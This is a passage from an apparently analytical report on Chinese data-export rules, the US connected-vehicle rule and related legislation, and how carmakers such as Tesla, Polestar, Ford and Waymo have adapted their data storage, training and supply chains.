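Free-trade-zone negative lists do little to ease the export of large training sets. Beijing's first list, 北京市商务局's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), restricted exterior footage containing faces, licence plates or road signs that did not meet national processing requirements. The 2025 edition, which 北京市政府 (the city government) posted in May 2026, includes all automotive data that the 2026 guidelines classify as important. A training set of 2,000 hours therefore needs the same assessment inside the Beijing zone as outside it.

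The Lingang zone in Shanghai has taken the opposite approach, with "positive" lists of data that companies may export freely. 上观新闻's *从首张“正面清单”到“电池护照”，临港样本持续打通汽车数据跨境“堵点* (2026) reports that the organisers consulted more than 20 companies, including Tesla and Porsche, and collected over 1,200 data fields that companies wanted to export. The first list contained 158 fields, for manufacturing, research and testing, after-sales service and the used-car trade. (This doesn't mean that officials rejected the rest, since they may have merged some fields or left them for later.)

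A second list followed in September 2025 and included libraries of driving scenes and simulated scenes. This is the best evidence that some material for driving AI can leave China without an assessment. However, the article gives no size limits, and the national guidelines issued five months later classified simulation files as important data once they exceed the limits on hours, images or vehicles. The list probably helps with small or carefully cleaned datasets.

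There appear to be no public figures on how many companies have applied to export driving footage or how many have succeeded. The closest case is a filing for after-sales data, which Ford's Chinese business completed a month after Lingang's first list. It was the first filing of its kind in China. Specialists then checked 764,000 of the exported records against the filing. The case shows that the zone's procedure works for repair and service records, but it does not show whether the regulator would approve a large set of street footage.

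### Whether the guidelines loosen or tighten the rules

The Chinese government says the guidelines will make data exports easier, and for much of the car business they probably will. DLA Piper notes that personal information on more than 100,000 people no longer counts as important data just because of the number of people. Vehicle identification numbers now become important data only when a company exports enough information in a year to identify a million people. Traffic data counts only if it covers at least 30 days, and images of faces too small to recognise don't count. Geopolitechs calls the guidelines generally good news for European carmakers.

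Huld is less optimistic. She thinks foreign companies working on connected or automated cars very likely hold important data, and she finds the procedures cumbersome and little in the guidelines fundamentally new. Bork, in *China Provides Clarity on Data Export*, says carmakers should be relieved to have clear rules, but that the many categories create new bureaucracy and new "areas of attack".

For training data, the stricter reading fits the text better. Under the 2021 list, a developer that blurred faces and licence plates and avoided sensitive places could argue that its street footage wasn't important data. Now the footage counts as important data once it reaches 2,000 hours, however well the developer has cleaned it. The final guidelines are also stricter than the draft, which applied the limits on hours and images only to training data and extracted features. The final version applies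 them to test scenes and raw exterior footage as well. The ministries dropped a limit of 50 million kilometres, but this made almost no difference to video, because footage would reach 2,000 hours long before the cars had driven that far.

Even so, the guidelines may have changed little in practice for large training sets. The surveying rules already kept most mapping data in China, and 段 and colleagues trace the limits on hours and images to those rules. A company that could not export its footage in 2025 for surveying reasons still can't in 2026, but it now knows that it needs two approvals. Whether the law keeps the data in China depends on how often the authorities grant those approvals, and nobody outside the government can tell without figures on them.

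### Talks with the European Union

China and the EU had met twice to discuss cross-border data by the time the guidelines came out, in a dialogue led by China's cyberspace regulator and the European Commission's trade department. European officials complained that the "important data" category was too vague and made it hard for companies to send even non-personal data to their headquarters. Some Chinese companies complained that Europe defines sensitive data too broadly and restricts transfers for research too tightly. The most concrete result so far appears to be an agreement to set up a working group on automotive data, and Geopolitechs sees the guidelines as part of China's effort to move it forward.

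The numerical limits partly address the European complaint, but the competitiveness test is as vague as anything in the 2021 provisions. The talks have covered only non-personal data, such as operating data from charging stations. There is no formal channel for personal data, partly because European officials worry about Chinese intelligence law. The talks therefore leave out footage in which people are recognisable, as well as some data sent from Europe to China. European law may treat battery readings as personal data when they are linked to a vehicle identification number, in which case a Chinese battery maker can't send them to its engineers in China without going through European procedures.

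## What US law bars, and where other countries stand

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting which connected-vehicle software and hardware can enter the American market. Whether a product is restricted depends on who made it, regardless of what it contains, whereas China's export rules depend mainly on a file's contents. Separate US rules restrict the data and chips that leave the country.

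### Legal basis and vehicles covered

The rule rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president has declared a national emergency, this law lets the government block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. In 2019, Executive Order 13873 declared such an emergency over communications technology and allowed the Commerce secretary to prohibit whole classes of transactions with "foreign adversaries". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that wrote the rule, applied it only to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia, although the official list of adversaries also includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

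The emergency powers law does not let the president regulate "information or informational materials". The bureau reads this as protecting expressive works such as films and news, not software that controls a car, though one commenter warned that the rule could be challenged in court. The bureau also says the rule adds no restrictions on sharing technology designs or technical documentation, so an American engineer can study a Chinese developer's documents without breaking this rule, even if the developer's software can't go into American cars.

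The rule covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) built mainly for public roads, including motorcycles but not bicycles, farm machinery or delivery robots. Trucks and buses are exempt because their supply chains are complicated, but in *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the risk from them grave and promised a separate rule. Ruter's test, the most direct public evidence of a supplier's remote access, was of a city bus, which would be too heavy for the American rule to cover.

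### What the rule prohibits

There are three prohibitions, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* summarises:

- From model year 2027, carmakers may not import for sale or sell cars containing covered software from suppliers with Chinese or Russian ties.
- From model year 2027, carmakers with such ties may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there and use no Chinese or Russian parts.
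- From model year 2030, importers may not bring in connectivity hardware from such suppliers. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.

The full text also bars carmakers with such ties from running commercial services with automated cars, which rules out Chinese robotaxi companies. These restrictions do not apply to cars already on the road.

A vehicle connectivity system is any item that directly enables two-way radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as a cellular modem or a Wi-Fi module. The definition excludes satellite-navigation receivers, car radios, key fobs, cameras, radar and lidar. Several commenters wanted the bureau to ban Chinese lidar, and it agreed that lidar could pose a security risk. It decided to regulate the link that sends sensor data out of the car instead, because sensors rarely have their own connection and their supply chains vary widely.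 An American car may therefore use Chinese cameras, as long as no Chinese supplier provides the modem or the software that runs the connection.

For automated driving, the rule covers only software. "Covered software" means applications, operating systems and the middleware between them, running on a system's main processors. It excludes firmware, the code that directly controls a single hardware device, because firmware usually comes with the device and banning it would effectively ban the hardware.

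The rule applies no matter how small the share of foreign code is. If one component of an automated driving system comes from a Chinese company, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the whole system as Chinese. It argues that a supplier could otherwise pad the software to get under a threshold. It also points out that nobody can find a single line of code that determines how a neural network will respond to a given scene, and that even a carmaker buying the system probably doesn't know everything it was trained on. Both points are reasons to doubt inspection of any supplier's driving model, including an American one. They support a ban on Chinese models only when combined with the separate claim that Beijing can compel Chinese companies.

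### Who counts as Chinese or Russian

Four groups meet the rule's test for Chinese or Russian ties:

- agents of either government, and anyone whose activities it directs or mostly finances;
- citizens and residents of either country, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents;
- organisations incorporated, headquartered or mainly doing business there;
- organisations anywhere that people or organisations in the first three groups own or control.

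An owner can count as controlling a company with only a minority of the shares, even if it has never used that control. In one of the bureau's examples, a company's board has eight members and needs a 75% majority for any significant decision. Three of the members are Chinese citizens, and their combined 37.5% of the votes is enough to block any such decision, so the company counts as Chinese-controlled. In another, a Chinese government fund counts as controlling a company because it holds a single special share, worth 1% of the company, that lets it appoint a director and veto mergers.

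### Five hard cases

The bureau refused to exempt software from Chinese subsidiaries that American companies wholly own, because Chinese law can compel a subsidiary regardless of who owns it. The American parent doesn't count as Chinese because of its subsidiary, so its other software stays legal. An engineer's Chinese citizenship alone doesn't bar the software either. If a Chinese engineer moved from a subsidiary in Shanghai to the parent's office in California and wrote the same code there, the company could use it.

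This creates a problem for a company that trains in China because its Chinese footage can't leave the country. If its Shanghai subsidiary trains an automated-driving model on that footage, an entity under Chinese jurisdiction has developed the model, so the company can't put it in American cars even if Beijing approves the export of the weights. Even if staff in California wrote the training code and the subsidiary only ran it, the subsidiary would probably still count as one of the developers. Under the connected-vehicle rule, the company can send its American model to Shanghai for further training but can't use the retrained version in American cars. Together, the Chinese and American rules give a global developer a strong legal reason to maintain a separate model for China.

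Whether the US restrictions cover a European carmaker with Chinese shareholders depends partly on how much power those shareholders have over the company. Polestar, a Swedish brand with a controlling Chinese owner, is clearly covered. A carmaker in which two Chinese investors hold 10% each and no other shareholder has more than 6% would be a harder case. The bureau adds up the votes of shareholders under Chinese jurisdiction and asks whether they form a majority or a "dominant minority", but it gives no percentage for the latter. Without a veto or seats on the board, 20% would probably not be enough to control the company. The people who oversee a carmaker can also bring it under the restrictions. In another of the bureau's examples, a foreign carmaker counts as subject to Chinese direction because one member of its supervisory committee has ties to the Chinese government and was once a director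 of a state-owned company.

Open-source code is exempt wherever its authors live. The bureau decided it was not well placed to judge individual contributors, and that anyone can look for problems in public code. A company loses the exemption if it modifies the code for its own product and doesn't share the result. The complete source code must also be available. The bureau notes that neural networks marketed as open source don't qualify if their developers withhold source code or training data. A driving system built on a Chinese model with public weights but secret training data would therefore not be exempt.

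Code written before 17 March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no company with ties to a foreign adversary maintains or alters it after that date. The bureau gave companies a year to move ownership and maintenance of old code out of China. The condition addresses the concern that a supplier might misuse a later update, but not the possibility that someone hid a flaw in the code before the deadline. Under this exemption, an American developer could arguably keep training a Chinese AI model from February 2026, because only American staff would have altered it since the deadline, even though a newer version from the same Chinese company would be illegal.

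The last case is driver assistance. The rule defines an automated driving system as one "capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task", which the bureau believes covers only Level 3 and above. A Chinese supplier may therefore provide Level 2 software that steers and brakes an American car, as long as the software isn't also part of the connectivity system. This is hard to justify on security grounds. The bureau worries that a compromised automated driving system could send dangerous commands through the car's internal network, but Level 2 software also sends commands to the steering and brakes. A human is supposed to supervise it but may not react in time.

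A company can also move a system across this boundary by upgrading it from Level 2 to Level 3 with an over-the-air update. The bureau treats adding an automated driving system to a finished car as manufacturing, so a carmaker planning such an upgrade would need to know where the software came from. The bureau would not promise an exemption for software with a single function, such as parking. It offers advisory opinions on specific transactions, normally within 60 days.

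### Declarations and permits

Companies are mostly responsible for checking their own compliance with the rule. At least 60 days before the first sale or import of a model year, a carmaker whose covered software has a foreign connection must submit a declaration of conformity. In it, the carmaker certifies that no supplier with Chinese or Russian ties designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software, and that the company has documents to support this. Hardware importers file similar declarations. The companies must keep their records for ten years.

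The proposed rule would have required companies to submit full lists of software or hardware components and the outside addresses the hardware communicates with. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped this requirement after objections about cost and confidentiality, though it can still demand the documents. Companies may also rely on their suppliers' statements, and an over-the-air update does not by itself require a new declaration. Under these rules, the government normally learns who made the software but doesn't examine what it does or audit its safety.

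A company that wants to make a prohibited sale can apply for a specific authorisation. Its application must explain how it would limit the Chinese or Russian government's access to the product. The bureau may then require outside audits, security standards, extra reports or changes to how the company is governed. It considers no single cybersecurity standard sufficient, but thinks a combination of measures could work. The bureau therefore accepts that safeguards could make a Chinese product safe enough, contrary to the strictest argument for exclusion. Its decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often it approves such sales.

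The rule also bars outside assessors with Chinese or Russian ties, so a Chinese testing laboratory can't provide the independent audit, however good its work is.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Congress is considering a stricter version of the rule. Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act on 29 April 2026, and Representatives Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced an identical House bill, H.R. 8730, on 11 May, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill unanimously, according to a July announcement from Moreno's office, *Moreno, Slotkin Win Broad Support to Defend American Auto Industry* (2026). The announcement quotes praise for the senators from General Motors, which the bill would protect from Chinese competitors.

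The latest House text goes further than the Commerce rule in several ways, which EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes:

| | Commerce rule | H.R. 8730, latest House text |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | Also Iran and North Korea |
| Vehicles | No sales by carmakers with Chinese or Russian ties, from model year 2027 | No vehicles primarily designed or made in a covered country or by a "foreign entity of concern", from 1 January 2027 |
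| Software | From model year 2027 | From model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware | From model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without one | From 1 January 2030 |
| Battery electronics | Not a separate category | Includes certain electronic systems in electric-vehicle batteries |
| Maximum civil penalty | $250,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the transaction's value if that is greater | $1.5 million, or five times the transaction's value if that is greater |
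| Expiry | No fixed date | 15 years after enactment, unless extended |

The vehicle ban would matter most to non-Chinese carmakers that build cars in China. The Commerce rule lets an American company import a car from a Chinese factory if the car's software and hardware comply. The bill could exclude the same car just because it was built in China. Penalties would rise quickly, since each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

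The bill would also be harder for a president to reverse than the Commerce Department's rule. The department can amend the rule or grant authorisations, and the rule depends on a national emergency that the president has to renew each year. If enacted, the bill would remain in force for 15 years regardless. The Commerce secretary could then extend it for five years at a time by certifying that national security still required it, after taking public comments and notifying Congress.

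The U.S. Senate version, the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), has aims beyond security. Its first finding is that foreign-controlled vehicles threaten "economic security, industrial competitiveness, and technological leadership". Dingell likewise cited government subsidies and unfair trade when the sponsors announced their agreement, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. A Chinese carmaker could not answer these objections by passing a security test, because even a perfectly secure car would compete with American ones. China's test for exporting algorithms also refers to industry competitiveness, so both governments are now mixing industrial policy with security.

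On 4 December the bill was on the House's list for possible action in the week of 7 December. Stumpf explains in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the bill needs a two-thirds majority under the fast procedure the House planned to use. The House had not voted on it by the end of 7 December, because the week's first votes were due at 6:30 p.m. on 8 December, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). If the House passes the bill, the Senate and the president still have to approve it.

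### What may leave the United States

The connected-vehicle rule regulates suppliers, not data transfers, so a car with no Chinese software could still send its data to a server in China without breaking the rule. A separate Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data by Countries of Concern or Covered Persons* (2025), covers some of these transfers. It took effect in April 2025.

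The Justice Department's rule restricts access to bulk data about Americans by six countries, including China and Russia, and by people and companies with close ties to them. The amount that counts as bulk depends on the kind of data. Precise location data, which places a person or device to within 1,000 metres, counts as bulk when it covers more than 1,000 American devices over 12 months. A connected car can count as a device. For location data about certain government sites, the rule applies to any amount.

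The rule forbids some transactions outright, including selling or licensing such data to a Chinese company. It allows others, such as hiring a Chinese contractor to process the data or employing someone in China who can see it, if the American company meets federal security requirements. A carmaker could therefore hire a company in Shanghai to label American footage with locations attached, but would have to keep the contractor from seeing the protected data in usable form. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or names are removed.

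For customer fleets, the American threshold is much lower than the Chinese one. Location data from 1,001 American cars triggers the Justice Department's rule, whereas China's limit for training data is 100,000 vehicles. Test fleets can reach China's limit more easily. Fifty test cars in China can reach the 2,000-hour limit in five days, but 50 test cars in America stay below the 1,000-device threshold however far they drive. The American cars' footage could still raise problems if it showed sensitive government sites or the faces of more than 1,000 people, since the rule also covers facial images used to identify people.

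The United States also restricts the computing power available for training in China. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement depends on the chips' destination, so it also applies to an American carmaker's own data centre in Shanghai. In May 2025 the department warned companies that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's, could also break American export rules. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy and began to consider licences case by case for chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. In December 2026 senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chip sales, EconoTimes reported.

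These controls affect driving AI because of China's data rules. A Chinese company can often rent advanced chips in another country, but it can't freely send its street footage there, so it has to train on that footage largely with the chips it can get inside China. The controls probably make this training slower and more expensive, but they haven't kept Xiaomi from competing with Nvidia's driving models. Driving models also have to be small enough to run in a car, so a chip shortage may matter less for them than for the largest chatbots. It would matter more for the large teacher models some developers use to train them.

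### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union has no equivalent of the American connected-vehicle rule. Its main restriction on data is the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China, which involved remote access by staff there. A European carmaker could face the same objection if its engineers in Shanghai viewed footage of identifiable faces recorded in Munich. But European law, unlike Chinese law, would not restrict 2,000 hours of footage because of its volume alone.

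The EU may also restrict suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate high-risk suppliers and limit the use of their components in critical sectors. The NIS Cooperation Group's recommendations on cars also favor such limits. The proposal could lead to something close to the American ban or affect only a few components.

Britain has data-protection rules similar to the EU's and has treated Chinese cars mainly as a problem for sensitive sites. In 2025 the government said there was no central ban on Chinese-made vehicles at military sites, but that individual sites could set stricter rules.

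Canada has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. It imposed a 100% surtax on Chinese electric vehicles in 2024, but agreed in January 2026 to let in up to 49,000 a year at a tariff of 6.1%. The Commerce rule bars importing these cars into the United States for sale, but it would not stop a Canadian from driving one to Detroit for the day. The car could then film American streets and send the data abroad.

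### Two blocs or many partial regimes

America's allies have not adopted its ban, and the United States does not treat their products as trusted in return, so the countries have not formed two blocs. Carmakers asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt software from allied countries, but it refused because a company based in an allied country may still have a Chinese owner or buy its software from China. German software is legal in American cars but normally requires a declaration of conformity, as does software from any other foreign country. Data rules also apply regardless of alliances. Chinese law restricts a Chinese carmaker's exports of footage from China to any country, including Russia.

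| Jurisdiction | Main restriction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| China | Exports of important data and some algorithms | What the data are and how much there is |
| United States | Foreign software, hardware and carmakers | The supplier's ties to China or Russia |
| United States | Exports of bulk personal data and advanced chips | The recipient or destination |
| EU and Britain | Exports of personal data | Whether people are identifiable and how well the destination protects them |
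| Canada | Imports of Chinese electric cars | Where the car was made and how many have already entered |

The result is that most restrictions are partial, but the barrier between the United States and China is much harder. It is highest for automated driving, where a Chinese-trained model can't enter the American market without special permission, and lower for driver assistance, which the Commerce rule leaves out. A European carmaker can sell a car with the same Chinese driver-assistance software in Berlin, Toronto and Chicago, provided the rest of the car complies. If it upgrades the software to Level 3, it needs a different supplier or a specific authorisation to sell the car in Chicago, but not necessarily in the other two cities.

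## What carmakers have done

Carmakers have responded to the Chinese rules mainly by storing data and developing software inside China. They have responded to the American rule mostly through changes to ownership, factories and markets, and little public evidence suggests that anyone has retrained a driving model because of it. Companies rarely explain such decisions in full, and tariffs, competition and local traffic conditions were often reasons for them too.

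### Tesla in China

Tesla develops its own driving software, mainly in the United States, and sells cars there and in China, so both countries' rules affect it directly. Its Shanghai data centre, which opened in 2021, let it store Chinese footage in China but did not solve the problem of training on it, because the engineers and most of the computers were in America.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train in China. Both claims simplify the law. China requires approval for large exports of footage, and Musk didn't say whether Tesla had applied. The United States required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China but had no general ban on training there. Musk also had a reason to blame governments, because he was explaining a delay to shareholders.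 His account is good evidence that Tesla had no workable way to train on its Chinese footage at the time, but it doesn't show that every legal route was closed.

Tesla worked around the restrictions by training on public online videos of Chinese streets and building Chinese road features in simulation. Musk gave the example of bus lanes, which ordinary cars may use only at certain hours. Public video can teach a model what Chinese signs and lane markings look like. It is less useful for teaching a model to drive, because it comes from other people's cameras and normally lacks steering and braking records.

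In February 2025, Tesla launched a less advanced Chinese version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla soon suspended the rollout pending regulatory approval, according to *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The suspension makes it hard to judge how well the workaround performed.

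#### Training in Shanghai

TechNode's *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue* (2026) reports that Tesla's AI training centre in Shanghai's Lingang free-trade zone began operating in February 2026. That month, Tesla vice-president Tao Lin said the company had a training centre in China and had already set up the capacity to train for the Chinese market, according to National Business Daily's *特斯拉上海数据中心“人去楼空”* (2026). Musk had called this impossible a year earlier. The United States relaxed its chip-licensing policy in January 2026, but no public evidence connects that change to the centre's opening or identifies the centre's chips.

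Tesla also hasn't said what the centre does. It might train a model from scratch, adjust an American one or mostly run tests. The cheapest approach would be to send the American weights to Shanghai and continue training them there on local footage. This would also explain why the Chinese system's features resemble those of American FSD. Tesla would then have two sets of weights derived from the same model.

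Bringing the Shanghai weights back to America would be harder. China's competitiveness test might apply, and the US rule would probably bar automated cars from using weights trained by a Chinese subsidiary. Tesla runs robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to National Business Daily's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If it wants its robotaxis and customer cars to share a model, it has a legal reason to keep the Shanghai weights separate.

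Tesla also works with Baidu, the Chinese internet company, on high-definition maps that comply with Chinese law. The legal cause is clearer here, because Chinese surveying law restricts who may make maps. It is less clear whether the maps feed directly into the driving software, which would make the Chinese system technically very different, or mainly help with route planning.

#### The closure rumour

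In August 2026 a social-media user claimed that Tesla had emptied the Shanghai data centre it had set up to prepare for FSD and withdrawn the team. A Tesla China insider told National Business Daily that this was untrue. The newspaper thought the rumour might have been mixed up with another about a list on Tesla's website of 12 places where customers could subscribe to FSD. China was missing from that list but was still on a separate list of places where the system could be used.

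The newspaper checked the lists itself but relied on one unnamed person for its information about the data centre. The December rollout makes a complete withdrawal less likely, but it doesn't prove that training continued in Shanghai, since Tesla could have used weights trained elsewhere.

#### The December rollout

Tesla had missed several targets by then. In January 2026 Musk predicted that China would approve FSD in February. On 21 May Tesla announced that FSD was available in China, although it was unclear when customers would get the main features. It then changed the Chinese name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" at regulators' request. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk said he hoped for approval that month.

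Tesla began the rollout the next day. Under the driver's supervision, the software can handle intersections, roundabouts, lane changes and motorway ramps. Until then, Chinese customers could use it only on highways. The package costs 64,000 yuan and initially works only in selected cars with Tesla's newer AI4 computer. Drivers must take over at motorway toll stations, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026).

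News reports disagree about how much China had approved. AsiaOne called the rollout a "meaningful regulatory breakthrough", whereas TechNode warned that it did not establish that Tesla had received the broader approval Musk wanted. TechNode's reading is safer because neither report describes an approval document, and Tesla may have had permission only for this release. The system remains Level 2, so drivers in China must still supervise it.

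Reuters could not identify which version of FSD the Chinese cars were receiving, so it is unclear whether Tesla's AI models have split along with its data. The cars might run the American weights with Chinese settings, an adjusted copy of those weights, or a separate model.

The data rules don't explain the whole delay, because Tesla also needed regulators' permission to release the software, wherever it had trained it. But the export limits put Tesla at a disadvantage to BYD and the brands that work with Huawei, which could train in China on footage they had collected there. These competitors introduced city driving features across many models while Tesla waited. Tesla's Chinese sales fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 4.7% for electric cars overall. The software delay may have contributed, as may prices and newer rival models.

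### Foreign carmakers that use Chinese software

Other foreign carmakers have avoided Tesla's problem by getting driving software from Chinese companies. Mercedes-Benz uses software from Momenta, a Chinese developer, for its CLA model in China, and from Nvidia for the American CLA. BMW chose Momenta for its new generation of electric cars in China and developed its system for other markets with the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Volkswagen formed a joint venture, Carizon, with the Chinese chip and software company Horizon Robotics, but develops driving software in Europe with Bosch.

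Using a Chinese supplier makes it much easier for a foreign carmaker to comply with China's data export rules. The supplier's engineers can view the footage and retrain the model in China, so the foreign headquarters needs little more than test scores. But the carmaker gives up some knowledge of how its own cars drive. Engineers in Stuttgart who want to see clips of the Chinese system failing face the same rules on remote access as Tesla.

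The law is unlikely to be the main reason for all of these partnerships. Mercedes invested in Momenta in 2017, four years before China passed the Data Security Law. Chinese suppliers know the local traffic, and Chinese customers expect features that many foreign carmakers were slow to develop, so a carmaker could reasonably have hired Momenta even if it had been free to send all its camera footage to Germany.

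BMW's choice of suppliers allows a rough comparison between restricted and open borders. When BMW and Qualcomm introduced their system in 2025, they said they had validated it for more than 60 countries. BMW therefore accommodated many national differences within one system but used another supplier for China. Chinese data rules could explain this choice, but so could Chinese competition, and the BMW case can't separate the two.

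The American rule doesn't fully explain why Mercedes uses Nvidia in the United States either, because it doesn't cover most driver assistance. Still, a Chinese supplier would be risky for a carmaker that hopes to upgrade its cars to Level 3.

### Chinese vehicles in Europe

Chinese manufacturers face similar but weaker pressure in Europe. Yutong, for instance, says it stores data from its Norwegian buses in Germany. Xpeng opened a research centre in Munich in 2025, which could help it adapt its driving software to European roads.

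Knowing that a company has a server or research centre in Germany is not enough to tell who can see its data. The company might store customer records in Europe but send technical logs elsewhere. To check a claim about local storage, an inspector would need the access logs as well as the data centre's address.

### Volvo and Polestar

Geely, a Chinese carmaker, controls both Volvo Cars and Polestar, but the US government has treated them differently. In May 2026 Volvo Cars announced that, after discussions with the Commerce Department and other US officials, it had received a specific authorisation to keep importing and selling connected cars. In June the department denied Polestar a specific authorisation, which bars it from selling new cars in the United States starting with model year 2027.

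Polestar could not solve the problem by moving production, because the obstacle was its owner. The Polestar 3 is already built at a Volvo plant in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). The Polestar 4 for American customers comes from South Korea, according to InsideEVs' *The U.S. Strongarms Polestar Out Of The American EV Market*.

The difference between the two decisions is harder to explain, and CarPro, an American car-buying site, calls it "an obvious head-scratcher". Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026) reports that Polestar told its dealers in August that it still didn't know why the government had banned it and not Volvo. The Commerce Department may have found a real difference in the companies' software, management or safeguards, or given weight to Volvo's larger American business.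 Outsiders can't rule out either explanation, so the two decisions are poor guidance for other companies with Chinese owners.

Polestar confirmed the denial in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 3 September, according to DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026). It does not plan to appeal and will concentrate on Europe, where it already delivers more than three-quarters of its cars, according to S&P Global's *US bans Polestar from selling vehicles amid tightening of China-linked connected-vehicle rules*. Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models* reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimate the revenue at risk in 2027 to be about $250 million, or 5% of the group's sales. Polestar can still sell its remaining unsold cars in the US and service existing ones.

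Polestar is the clearest case of the American rule forcing a carmaker to change, but the change is not a second driving model. When a government bars a company because of its owner, writing separate software for that market doesn't lift the ban.

The Italian tyre maker Pirelli warned that the United States might ban one of its products because of a large Chinese minority shareholder, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The Italian government then limited how many board members that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would start making the product at an American plant. Some American bills would go further by adding ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China, according to Yu's *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (2026).

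### Ford and the Lincoln Nautilus

Ford builds the Lincoln Nautilus, a sport utility vehicle, in China and imports it into the United States. Ford develops the car's software in America but installs it at the factory in China. In June 2026 Ford said this meant it needed government permission to keep selling the car, and it asked for a specific authorisation. It expected to start importing the 2027 model in January.

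By August the Commerce Department had told Ford it didn't need one, according to Carscoops' *Ford Will Stop Importing Lincoln's Best-Seller From China* (2026), which cites Reuters. That makes sense if the worry is who wrote the code and who can update it. But even with a large legal department, Ford got the answer wrong, or at least wasn't confident enough to rely on the right one. The Bureau of Industry and Security can issue general authorisations for whole classes of low-risk transactions that the rule would otherwise prohibit. Public guidance on American software installed in China would have spared other carmakers the same uncertainty.

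In the same month, Ford announced that it would move production of some Lincoln models, including the American Nautilus, from China to the United States starting in 2030. The Nautilus faces a 52.5% tariff as well as the connected-vehicle rule. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that both had led to the decision and that tariffs were the main cause, according to JRJ's *高关税与技术限制双重施压* (2026). China Economic Review's *Ford to move some Lincoln production from China to US* (2026) reports that he also said Ford made the decision "as soon as the policy of the administration was set", referring to the tariffs. He was speaking in a joint interview with the US commerce secretary, so he had reason to present the move as a success for the government's policy.

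Ford already writes the software in America, so the move would not change that. The case therefore has a lot to do with trade policy but very little to do with AI.

Ford is also under political pressure that goes beyond the rule. In a letter to the company, the US Department of Transportation (2026) criticised the 2030 date, Ford's joint venture with Geely in Spain and its talks with BYD about hybrid components. The connected-vehicle rule doesn't prohibit a factory in Spain or hybrid parts unrelated to connectivity, but such a letter might still lead a carmaker to avoid Chinese partners altogether. The Connected Vehicle Security Act would be a more immediate problem, because it could bar Chinese-built cars from January 2027, three years before Ford plans to start moving production.

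General Motors has made a similar choice. It plans to move production of the Buick Envision from China to Kansas from 2028, and it has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. The demand on suppliers seems broader than the rule's hardware ban and takes effect earlier. GM may be preparing for stricter laws, or for tariffs and shortages unrelated to data.

### Waymo's vans and the Chinese robotaxi companies

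Waymo puts its American driving system into a van that Zeekr, another Geely brand, builds in China. Waymo says the vans arrive without a connection to outside networks and that it adds its own sensors, computers and software in Arizona. If so, Waymo can probably keep using the vans under the Commerce rule. An inspector could check part of Waymo's claim by looking for radio equipment in a newly delivered van.

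The Connected Vehicle Security Act might prevent Waymo from using the Zeekr van. However, Waymo also has an agreement to use Hyundai cars built in Georgia, so it would have to spend time and money replacing the van but could keep using its driving model.

Chinese robotaxi companies have fewer ways to adapt, because the rule bars their commercial services. Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu all tested in California but have expanded elsewhere. WeRide carries passengers in Abu Dhabi, and in 2025 Pony.ai received a permit to test in Luxembourg. Baidu has agreed to provide cars for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft outside the United States.

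The rule moved less testing out of the United States than "relocation" suggests. California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021 after a crash, more than three years before the Commerce Department issued the rule. Gulf governments also welcomed robotaxis, and most Chinese developers had always done the bulk of their testing at home. The rule closed a market that these companies might later have entered on a large scale. It also prevented them from gaining experience on American roads through a commercial service, which matters more for their AI than losing a few test cars.

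### The companies compared

The table separates what a rule requires from other reasons for a company's conduct. "Not public" means there appears to be no reliable public account.

| Company and market | Where data are stored | Where models are trained | Who writes the driving code | Rule that forces a change | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in China | Shanghai | United States; Shanghai since February 2026, according to reports | Tesla | Chinese export limits and surveying law | Local traffic, competition, product approval |
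| Mercedes-Benz and BMW in China | Not public | Not public | Momenta, with the carmakers | None requires a Chinese supplier | Speed, local knowledge |
| Volkswagen in China | Not public | Not public | Carizon and other partners | None requires a Chinese supplier | Speed, local knowledge |
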